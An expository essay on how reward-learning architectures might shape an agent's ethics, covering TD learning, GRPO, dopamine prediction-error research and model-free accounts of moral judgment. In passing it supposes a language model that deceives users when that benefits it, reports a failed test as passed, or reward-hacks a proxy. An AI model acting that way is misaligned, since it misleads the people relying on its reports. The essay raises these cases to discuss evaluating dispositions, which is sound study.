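# How Reward-Learning Architectures Shape the Ethics an Agent Develops

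## The parts of a reward-learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behavior to make higher numbers more likely. The agent may be a program that plays a board game, a robot, or a language model like those behind ChatGPT. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how people and other animals learn from food, money or pain. That overlap raises a question about ethics. If this way of learning helps produce certain tendencies in animals, such as a pull toward quick rewards, will an artificial agent that learns the same way develop them too?

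An *ethical disposition* is a stable tendency in how an agent treats others, rules, harms and the future. The argument that reward learning gives AI agents particular ethical dispositions has three steps:

1. Brains learn from reward prediction errors, the gaps between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got.
2. This learning helps explain habits, addiction and some moral behavior.
3. AI agents that learn in the same way will therefore acquire similar dispositions.

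Several sources contain parts of the argument. *From computational ethics to morality* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, drives reward learning, and applies theorems about reinforcement learning to ethical behavior. Julia Haas, a researcher at DeepMind, has a more hopeful version. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, she argues that the mind assigns value to abstract things such as justice as well as to food or fire. If human morality rests on that ability, designers might be able to give artificial agents something like it.

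Each of the three steps can fail even if the other two hold. Dopamine might carry something other than a prediction error, or carry one only in some circumstances. Prediction errors might drive a rat's lever pressing but have little to do with why a person keeps a promise. Burr and Keeling's *Building machines that learn and think about morality* relates two-process accounts of moral reasoning to two forms of machine learning. Such work suggests that moral choice can be described in terms of reinforcement learning, but showing that it comes from reinforcement learning takes much more. For AI, the argument holds only if artificial agents learn as brains do and if the way they learn, rather than what earns reward, determines their dispositions. But an agent rewarded for sharing can run the same learning rule as one rewarded for stealing.

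The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to brains. For example, a trading program might be short-sighted because its designer gave it a short horizon, regardless of what dopamine does.

### From reward to value

The standard description of reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, s, which represents all the information about its situation that bears on what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, a. One step later it receives a *reward*, r, which is always a single number, and enters a new state, s′. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, π, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

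The *return*, G, is the total reward from a given moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The symbol γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies future reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 10, and at γ = 0.99 it adds up to 100. Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience, since it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

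The *value* of a state, V(s), is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it starts there and follows its policy. A *value function* assigns such an estimate to every state. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value if it leads to states that give large rewards.

To learn these values, an agent could wait until a task is over, add up the rewards and correct its estimates afterwards. Temporal-difference learning corrects them after every step instead, using the estimate for the new state as a stand-in for all the rewards still to come. The correction depends on the *prediction error*, δ (delta):

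δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In words, the error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the state the agent has reached, minus the value of the state it has left. The agent then revises the old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The arrow means "replace with". The symbol α (alpha) is the learning rate, usually a small fraction, which sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

Suppose a delivery robot travels from a depot through a corridor to a door, where it gets a reward of 10 and the trip ends. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. On the first trip, nothing changes until the robot reaches the door. Then δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of the corridor rises to 5. On the second trip, stepping from the depot into the corridor produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, although the robot has received no reward on that trip. The value of the depot rises to 2.25.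 After many trips, the corridor's value settles at 10 and the depot's at 9, and the errors on the route fall to zero. If the designer then removes the reward, the last step of the next trip gives δ = −10.

The agent learns nothing from a large reward once it fully predicts that reward. During learning, the prediction errors (δ) also shift from the reward to earlier events that predict it. This pattern led neuroscientists to compare δ with the firing of dopamine neurons.

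### Reward, value and motive

Discussions of what a reward-learning agent "wants" often confuse the reward its designer sets, the value it estimates and what motivates it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value among the practical pitfalls of the field. When the subject is ethics, confusing either one with motive causes more trouble.

Reward comes from outside the learning process. The robot's designer sets a reward of 10 for reaching the door, perhaps because arrivals are easier to count than delivered parcels, and the robot gets the same 10 if it arrives without its parcel. Value is the agent's own estimate of future reward. It can be wrong, and it goes out of date when the world changes. Motive is what leads the agent to choose one action over another. It might be a value estimate, a trained tendency with no estimate behind it, or a goal the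 agent represents.

One way to find the robot's motive is to move the reward from the door to a window, announce the change to the robot, and watch where it goes, provided it can understand the announcement. If reward itself guides its choices, it should head for the window at once. If it runs on stored values, it will keep going to the door until enough unrewarded trips have lowered its old estimate. If training has left it with a goal of reaching doors, it may keep visiting the door even if it correctly believes the reward is at the window.

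Sripada's talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* is about whether such agents can deserve praise or blame. Sripada takes the reward function (the rule that assigns rewards) to be what the agent seeks for its own sake. In Sripada's example, an agent's reward function ranks cheese above grapes. If the agent's values are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it can choose only the actions that lead to cheese. This follows for an agent that optimizes perfectly, but whether training on reward makes real, imperfect agents seek reward is disputed.

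In people the distinction is harder to draw, because nobody writes down a reward function and the brain probably has no single master reward signal. Sripada acknowledges some of this difficulty. In his talk's account, inborn likings, such as for company and displays of athletic skill, lead a child to become attached to a particular football team, and the team's results then produce reward signals in the child's brain. Experience therefore partly shapes even what counts as rewarding.

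An agent's *motivation architecture* consists of its reward source, value estimates, learning rule, time horizon and method of selecting actions. Two agents can share one of these parts and differ in all the others, so "it learns from reward" describes little of an agent's architecture.

### Three families of method

A *value-based method* learns what each action is worth and picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random choices that let it discover alternatives. The best-known example, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and updates it much as temporal-difference learning updates V:

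Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term with "max" is the estimated value of the best action available in the new state. The expression in square brackets is again a prediction error.

A *policy-gradient method* can do without such estimates. It treats the policy as an adjustable function, usually a neural network with parameters θ (theta), and changes the parameters directly:

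θ ← θ + αG ∇log π(a|s)

The last part, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely in that state. Multiplying it by the return G gives a large push to actions followed by high returns and a small push to those followed by low returns. Designers usually subtract a baseline from G, such as the average return, so that an action becomes more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. The baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing the expected direction of learning.

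*Actor-critic methods* combine the two ideas, with a policy as the actor and a value function as the critic. After each step, the critic computes δ, which measures how much better or worse the last action went than expected. The same number is used to correct the critic's estimate and to train the actor. Neuroscientists have found this arrangement fairly easy to map onto the anatomy of the mammalian brain.

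The families also differ in how they choose actions. In a value-based agent, a tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can switch the choice entirely from one action to the other. A policy-gradient agent changes its probabilities gradually and can settle on a mixture of actions, which is useful in a game like poker, where a good player bluffs only some of the time. Experiments are needed to determine how much these differences affect behavior under the same reward.

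### How language models learn from reward

A language model starts its training without any reward. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers. They apply reinforcement learning after that, when the network can already write.

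Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) apply the standard terms to language models in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the model. In the setting they study, the model receives one reward for the whole answer. They compare this to a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and gets one score. Their objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, with no discount factor.

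The reward usually comes from one of two sources. The older is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. From then on, the reward model does the scoring. The other source is a check of whether the answer is correct. *Relax* (2026) gives the examples of unit tests for computer code and symbolic checkers for mathematics. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats both kinds of reward as proxies for what developers care about, and these proxies can become less accurate as the policy changes.

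Two algorithms dominate the published work. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method with a separate value network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value network and compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a math problem and a checker passes two, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct answers a score of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

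GRPO still has something like a prediction error, since the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. But GRPO doesn't learn an estimate of future reward that the agent revises from step to step, which is the core of temporal-difference learning. PPO does learn such an estimate but uses it only to compute updates, and the model still picks its tokens from the policy.

Reinforcement learning for language models is mostly policy-gradient training of a pretrained network. According to *MInTRL* (2026), most methods for learning from checkable results build on policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, and researchers have extended this training to agents that use tools over long tasks. Companies may use other methods in training runs they do not describe. A claim about value-based agents, for instance that Q-learning makes them reckless in some game, might also hold for language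 models, but it would need separate evidence.

The pretrained network also strongly affects what a model can learn from reward. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only when they produced a particular film quotation. One model, Qwen2-7B, already produced it 3.5% of the time, and training raised that to 99.9%. Another, Qwen3-8B, essentially never produced it, so it never earned a reward and its rate stayed at zero. The researchers then taught Qwen3-8B the quotation by example, which brought its rate to about 43%, and reinforcement learning raised it from there to 100%.

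This limit on reinforcement learning can depend on how reward is given. A different model solved one competition math problem about 4% of the time. Training with all-or-nothing reward raised that rate to only about 10%, while training with partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%.

None of these tests concerned ethics, and a quotation is much simpler than a disposition. Still, the tests suggest that sparse rewards mainly strengthen behavior a model already shows sometimes. A language model gets much of that behavior from human writing. This complicates the comparison with brains, because a model could pick up a human-like preference for quick rewards from its training text even if its learning rule contributed nothing.

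### Evidence of a disposition

Most language models will say that lying is wrong. This answer is weak evidence of how they behave, because pretraining on human writing and rewards for approved wording could each produce it in a model that deceives users when doing so benefits it. A model's choices are better evidence, including its choices about what to say. For example, an observer can learn more from a model reporting that a test passed when it failed than from the model's essay on honesty.

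The choices also have to span varied situations, because a robot that steers around a bystander on one map may only have learned that map. Testers can vary the stakes, who could be harmed, the delay before the harm, and whether the instructions mention the relevant rule. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark for moral alignment in agents that make sequences of decisions, which suits this question better than a questionnaire.

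To trace a disposition to the architecture, researchers need to compare agents that face the same tasks and rewards but differ in one part, such as the learning rule. For a language model, they can at least compare the same network before and after reinforcement learning. They also need to rule out inability, since an agent that leaves a companion trapped may never have discovered that a lever opens the cage.

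## Dopamine as a prediction-error signal

The claim that brains learn from reward prediction errors rests largely on evidence from a small group of neurons in the midbrain. They release dopamine into areas involved in motivation and choice, including the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) then compared the recordings with temporal-difference learning and found a close match.

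### The recordings

Dopamine neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or received a little fruit juice. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not cause this burst. Most of the neurons responded (55 to 80%, depending on the response), and they fired in much the same way for different rewards.

In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the burst came after the light instead of after the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its usual rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. Nothing in the room marked that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain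 must have been keeping time.

The neurons' responses changed during training and dipped when expected juice did not arrive, as a prediction error should. A signal that only registered juice would have done neither. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, recorded the neurons while monkeys were learning to link pictures with a drink, and concluded that the neurons tracked the error during learning too.

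The theory also explains an older result from psychology called blocking. Suppose a rat learns that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then plays a sound along with the light before giving the same food. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound because the light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

### Five trials of learning

Suppose a light is followed by juice, which gives a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at 0. If the wait between light and juice counts as a single step, the prediction error at the light equals the light's current value, and the error at the juice is the reward minus that value. On the fifth trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

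| Trial | Light's value, and error when it comes on | Reward | Error when the juice is due | Light's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |
| 5 | 0.9375 | 0 | −0.9375 | 0.46875 |

By the fourth trial, most of the error has moved from the juice to the light, as the burst did in the monkeys. The fifth trial produces a negative error, which corresponds to the dip. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so it can only signal a negative error by firing below its resting rate.

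In the table, the two errors add up to 1 on every rewarded trial. Real dopamine neurons are less tidy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, notes in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades. (Byrnes has since warned that the post contains important errors, though mostly about anatomy.)

The single step also relies on the assumption that the brain represents the wait after the light as a chain of moments, each with its own contribution to the prediction. Schultz and colleagues needed this assumption to get the timing of the dip right, but they admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might represent time this way. Much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

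### Replacing reward with dopamine

Researchers use optogenetics to test whether dopamine causes learning or only accompanies it, which recordings can't show. The technique makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst of about 200 milliseconds after an unexpected reward. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, imitated this burst with a pulse of light in mice and found that it was enough to reinforce an action. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that untrained mice readily learned to press a lever for dopamine stimulation. Mice press less for food once they are full, but their pressing for stimulation did not decline this way.

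Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, tested whether artificial dopamine would also reproduce the pattern in Schultz's recordings. On each trial, a mouse smelled one of two odors. After one odor, the researchers stimulated dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, on three-quarters of trials. They matched the strength of the stimulation to each mouse's response to a drop of water, but no water followed either odor. Over days of training, the stimulation came to play the role that juice had played in Schultz's recordings. Dopamine began to rise at the odor paired with stimulation and to dip when the stimulation failed to come, and the response to the stimulation itself shrank when the odor had predicted it.

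These learned signals were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. The researchers suggest this was because the stimulation was too local or lacked something that normally comes with a natural reward.

They also looked for where the brain does the subtraction. During training, D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens came to respond more and more to the odor but not to the dopamine that followed, as a value estimate should. The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended. During long, steady stimulation, it settled below its resting level. This matches the prediction-error formula, since with no reward and a constant value V, the error is γV − V, which is negative if γ is below 1. So this circuit seems to compute something close to a temporal-difference error before any training.

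Another of their experiments used real water. Silencing the nucleus accumbens with a drug reduced the dopamine response to an odor that predicted water and greatly increased the response to the water itself. The response to unpredicted water did not change. Dopamine responded as if the mice no longer expected the water after the odor.

In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) collected reactions in June 2026 to the work by Campbell and colleagues. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thought it strengthened the prediction-error model. Kauê Costa, a psychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wanted evidence that the stimulation changes an animal's choices. Campbell and colleagues had measured only facial movements, and some mice showed the change in dopamine without a detectable change in movement. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory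 did the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine.

### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

In the five-trial example, the light has one value, so every dopamine neuron should signal the same error. In *distributional coding*, some neurons respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones, and the estimates linked to them diverge.

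Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice, with equal probability. An estimate that adjusts equally fast to positive and negative errors will hover around the average, 5. One that adjusts three times as fast to positive errors as to negative ones will settle around 7.5, where an upward error of 2.5 with triple weight balances a downward error of 7.5. An estimate with the opposite bias will settle around 2.5. If 6 drops now arrive, the optimistic estimate produces an error of −1.5 and the pessimistic one an error of +3.5, so the dopamine neuron signaling the first error fires below its baseline rate while the neuron signaling the second fires above it.

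In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that dopamine neurons together encode a distribution of possible rewards. In recordings from mice, they found that neurons differed in the size of reward at which their response switched from a dip in firing to a burst. Neurons that switched at larger rewards also tended to amplify positive errors more.

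Together, these estimates describe the range of possible rewards. An agent that stores only averages can't tell a guaranteed reward of 5 from a gamble between 0 and 10, a distinction it needs in order to be cautious about rare disasters. Distributional coding amends the prediction-error theory without replacing it, since each neuron still signals a prediction error. Neurons may also differ in their time horizons.

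### Learning backward from a reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) posed a more serious challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns what tends to follow a cue. Jeong and colleagues propose that the animal instead looks back in memory after an important event, such as a reward, to find what came before it. If a cue preceded the reward more often than chance would predict, the animal treats the cue as a likely cause.

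The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and food comes 10 times, always just after the tone. The forward probability, that food follows a tone, is 10%, while the backward probability, that a tone preceded the food, is 100%. An animal that stores only the backward probability can use Bayes' rule to calculate the forward one, multiplying the backward probability by the number of rewards and dividing by the number of tones, which gives 100% × 10/100 = 10%.

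On this account, dopamine marks an event as one whose cause is worth learning. The model is called ANCCR, pronounced "anchor", for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". In simulations it reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking. Stimulation experiments don't easily separate the theories either, because artificial dopamine could teach an animal by marking an event as important. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests on which the theories disagree, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Four of them show the contrast:

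| Situation | If dopamine is a prediction error | If ANCCR is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get sugar water at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly | Response grows | It grew in every mouse |
| The wait from cue to sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| The cue stops leading to sugar | Response to the cue fades along with anticipatory licking | Response outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
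| A second cue comes before the first cue's sugar | Dip | Weaker burst | Weaker burst |

They concluded that dopamine release conveys causal associations rather than prediction errors. But the predictions in the second column depend on what the animal is assumed to track. The dip in the last row, for example, follows from a model that starts a new trial at every cue and discards the reward still expected from the previous cue. A model that retained the first cue might not predict a dip.

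Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended prediction errors along these lines. They trained mice by giving them water after odor A 75% of the time, then added extra water on trials without odor A. The extra water came without warning for some mice and after a new odor, C, for others. In both groups, odor A preceded half of all the rewards, so a purely backward measure would be the same for both. But the mice given unannounced water licked less after odor A, and their dopamine response to it fell. In the mice given announced water, the licking held up and the dopamine response fell much less.

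Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the model gives value to the waiting time between trials. The error at odor A is the value after the odor minus the value just before it. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so odor A brings less of an improvement. When odor C announces the extra water, a mouse expects little while it waits. The simplest temporal-difference model failed because it gave the waiting time no value. Including what an animal expects between trials is reasonable, but a theory becomes hard to refute if researchers can keep adding such assumptions. Qian and colleagues partly address this concern with artificial neural networks, which developed a similar representation when trained by temporal-difference learning.

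*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) has since added evidence for the retrospective account. Mice first learned that either of two tones, A and B, could be followed by sugar. They then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped responding to it. Normally, mice relearn such a link within a few trials, which suggests that the old memory survives. But mice that spent the following days hearing only tone B, still followed by sugar half the time, later relearned tone A much more slowly. On the retrospective account, the link between sugar and tone A weakens each time sugar arrives without tone A before it. In a related experiment, suppressing dopamine when the sugar arrived after tone B preserved the memory of tone A. A basic temporal-difference model does not revise the value of tone A on trials without that tone. More elaborate models,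 in which animals infer that the situation has changed, also failed to predict the full set of results.

The standard theory also has difficulty explaining the pace of learning. In the five-trial example, the light's value depends on the number of trials. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, and that extra trials within a fixed period brought no extra learning. A temporal-difference model could match these results if its learning rate rose with the time between rewards, but the standard theory doesn't explain why it should.

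The debate is unresolved. Campbell and colleagues' circuit is strong evidence that part of the mouse brain computes something like a temporal-difference error. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the rival model, ANCCR, told Mesa that the finding did not "totally rule out" his model, which also involves comparing the current state with the previous one. The memory experiments are hard to explain by forward prediction alone. Brains may well do both kinds of learning.

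### Signals about more than value

A separate objection is that dopamine may carry prediction errors about more than value. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, reviewed studies in rats and humans and argued that brief changes in dopamine firing carry much richer information. Suppose an animal expects one drink and gets another that it likes equally well. The value error is zero, so under the standard theory dopamine neurons should keep firing at their resting rate. If the neurons also help the animal learn which drink to expect, they should respond to the change. Kahnt and Schoenbaum cite a 2017 study by Takahashi and colleagues, who found that dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting a reward's sensory features.

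In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) reversed the usual order by presenting a cue just after a reward. Animals normally learn about such a cue, including which reward came before it. This learning disappeared when the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue. They interpret dopamine as a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

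Dopamine also responds to things that have no obvious value. Schultz and colleagues had noticed that new stimuli activated dopamine neurons for the first few presentations. Animals usually learn less about a cue they have already met many times without consequence. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) showed that raising or lowering dopamine in mice during those early encounters changed how well the mice later learned about the cue.

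If these findings are right, dopamine helps animals learn which events follow which, as well as how good those events are. Habits may depend on another kind of teaching signal, one that does not encode value.

### Prediction errors inside language models

Researchers have also looked for values and prediction errors inside language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a text game in which it chose left or right twice and then received a reward. They did not retrain the model between rounds, so it could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. It did better than chance and often found the best route. A Q-learning program matched its choices better than one that accounted only for the next reward.

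The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature's activity correlated at 0.58 with the Q-learning program's prediction errors. When they switched this feature off, the model played worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off a feature unrelated to the errors did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

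Similar features appeared in a test without rewards, in which the model read a sequence of names produced by a random walk through a network and predicted which would come next. The error-like features may therefore be part of a general ability to predict sequences. According to the researchers, they arose from training on next-token prediction alone, so finding them in a model doesn't show that reward training put them there.

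In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied models solving ordinary problems, mostly in mathematics. They trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call "value neurons". Another probe predicted how much each paragraph of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. They call the neurons it relies on "dopamine neurons".

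Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero. The model's accuracy on a math test fell from 75% to 20%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the value neurons in one of the layers barely affected the model's recall of facts. They call this causal evidence preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might pick out different neurons, and some of the chosen neurons may just be unusually active, so removing them could damage the model for reasons unrelated to value.

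The biological names also imply more than the experiments showed. "Value" in this study is the chance of a correct answer, which a model could track without being motivated by it. Dopamine in brains changes the connections that produce later behavior, but the "dopamine neurons" in a language model are not known to change its weights. The researchers also had models propose four possible next steps at a time and used the probe to pick one, which raised average accuracy to 72%, from 66% with random picks.

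### How much of the first step survives

The argument about AI depends on brains learning partly from prediction errors, and there is good evidence that they do. In monkeys and mice, dopamine often behaves like a temporal-difference error, and short artificial bursts of it can teach an animal to repeat an action. The stronger claim, that dopamine carries a single number about reward and that this number explains reward learning, looks wrong or at least badly incomplete.

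If brains also search backward for the causes of a reward, or learn which flavor follows which sound, then a Q-learning agent learns in only some of the ways they do.

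## Habit, planning and reflex in moral judgment

If brains learn partly from prediction errors, that learning might also shape what people find right or wrong. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly on judgments about harm. For example, many people would refuse to push a man off a bridge to save five others, but would accept saving the five in another way that also killed him. The proposed explanations distinguish three ways of controlling behavior (habit, planning and reflex), which can favor different acts in the same situation.

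### Stored values, predictions and reflexes

Q-learning is an example of *model-free* control. The agent stores a value for each action in each situation, but keeps no record of what the action leads to or why it was good.

In *model-based* control, the agent predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best expected results. It can change course as soon as it learns that the world has changed, whereas a model-free agent needs new experience first. But planning takes far more computation. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million ten-step sequences.

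In a *Pavlovian response*, a prediction of something good or bad triggers built-in approach or withdrawal. An animal has to learn that a tone predicts a shock, but it doesn't have to learn to freeze when it hears the tone. It may freeze even when running would prevent the shock.

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) describes the *devaluation test*, which researchers use to tell a habit from a goal-directed act. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the rat, feeds it until it loses interest in food, and returns it to the lever. Experimenters usually withhold food during the test so that the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that was pressing to get food should now stop. Rats do stop under some conditions, but under others they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food. Model-free control easily explains the continued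 pressing, because the lever's stored value dates from when the rat was hungry.

### Aversion to the act itself

Cushman, a psychologist, proposed that human moral judgment draws on both kinds of control. A child who hits or pushes others sees them cry and gets scolded, so these acts acquire negative stored values. Later, the person feels averse to the act itself, whatever it would achieve. Planning produces cost-benefit judgments by comparing the expected results of acting and not acting. Philosophers call the view that only consequences matter *consequentialism*, and the view that some acts are wrong in themselves *deontology*. Cushman's proposal concerns the psychology behind such judgments and does not settle which view is correct.

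Some of the evidence comes from harmless acts that look harmful. In a 2012 study by Cushman and colleagues, participants used a hammer to hit a plastic pipe that looked like a person's leg, and "shot" an experimenter with a replica gun. Although they knew nobody would get hurt, their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements that didn't look harmful. If the thought of an injury had caused this, watching should have had much the same effect.

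Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used a questionnaire to measure the two kinds of aversion separately. People rated how upset they would feel about performing acts that only look harmful, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and about seeing injuries, such as a football player breaking a leg. Aversion to the acts strongly predicted how harshly people judged others who harmed one person to save several, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Aversion to the injuries predicted these judgments weakly or not at all.

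The proposal could also help explain why people judge it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Stored values attach mainly to actions, and doing nothing is not an action with its own history of reward. So the aversion to poisoning can be automatic, while condemning someone for withholding the antidote takes some thought about consequences. In a brain-imaging study that Cushman cites, activity in regions involved in deliberate control rose with people's condemnation of harmful omissions, but not of harmful actions.

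Most people who dislike firing a replica gun have never shot anyone, so the aversion can't come only from personal experience. Cushman points to studies in which people acquired similar reactions by watching others or being told what would happen. These findings make the theory more plausible but also harder to test, since almost any aversion could have come from a film or a warning.

*Can Model-Free Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) raises the more basic objection that people learn to avoid many actions without thinking them wrong. Someone who has burned a hand on a stove avoids touching stoves but doesn't condemn people who touch them. Moral judgment must therefore involve something besides a negative stored value. Ayars also found little evidence for a central prediction of the theory, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make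 different moral judgments.

Cushman accepts that the theory covers only some moral rules. Aversion to sibling incest seems partly innate, and depends on cues such as having grown up in the same home. People also follow explicit rules, such as a ban on eating pork, which they learn and apply by deliberate thought. So a refusal to consider consequences does not by itself show that a judgment came from model-free learning.

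### The push and the trapdoor

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) makes a similar proposal that also includes Pavlovian responses. It starts from two versions of the trolley dilemma. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander is on a footbridge above the track with a large man whose body would stop the trolley. In the push case, the bystander can push the man off the bridge, and in the trapdoor case, the bystander can flip a switch that drops him through a trapdoor. Either action kills the man and saves the five workers, but people are much less willing to endorse the push.

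Planning favors acting in both the switch and push cases, provided the planner cares about the lives and counts them equally. The model-free system treats the cases differently because pushing people has often led to bad results and flipping switches has not. The Pavlovian system holds the body still when it predicts something awful. That favors doing nothing in both cases, but more strongly in the push case if physical contact brings to mind a fearful face or a scream.

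Crockett describes the three systems as experts that each vote for an action. Mathematically, the three systems' values for each action add up, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. If doing nothing has a value of 0 and acting has a total value of V, the probability of acting is 1/(1 + e^−V), where e is about 2.72. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Contribution to the value of acting | Push | Trapdoor |
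|---|---|---|
| Model-based | +2 | +2 |
| Model-free | −1.5 | 0 |
| Pavlovian | −1.5 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |
| Probability of acting | 27% | 73% |

The majority judgments in the two cases are opposite, although the cost-benefit reasoning is the same. This can happen even if people value the man's life equally in both cases.

Several earlier findings fit the proposal. Stress shifts people from model-based toward model-free control and makes them more likely to refuse to sacrifice one person for several. Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that seems to combine the two kinds of value, makes people less likely to refuse in cases like the push. But with three contributions to adjust, the theory could fit almost any pattern of judgments, so testing it requires experiments that measure each contribution separately.

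The dilemmas have another weakness. The bystander has to act to save the five, but can obey the rule against killing by doing nothing. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* points out that standard dilemmas therefore confuse moral preferences with a general tendency to act or hold back. For example, a person who did nothing because the thought of blood made them freeze would appear to be following the rule on principle.

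### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

In a third version, the side-track case, the switch sends the trolley onto another track, where it kills a large man standing there. People judge this less harshly than the trapdoor case, although in both cases the bystander flips a switch and the same number of people die. In the trapdoor case, the man's death is a means of saving the five because his body stops the trolley, whereas in the side-track case it is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the track were empty.

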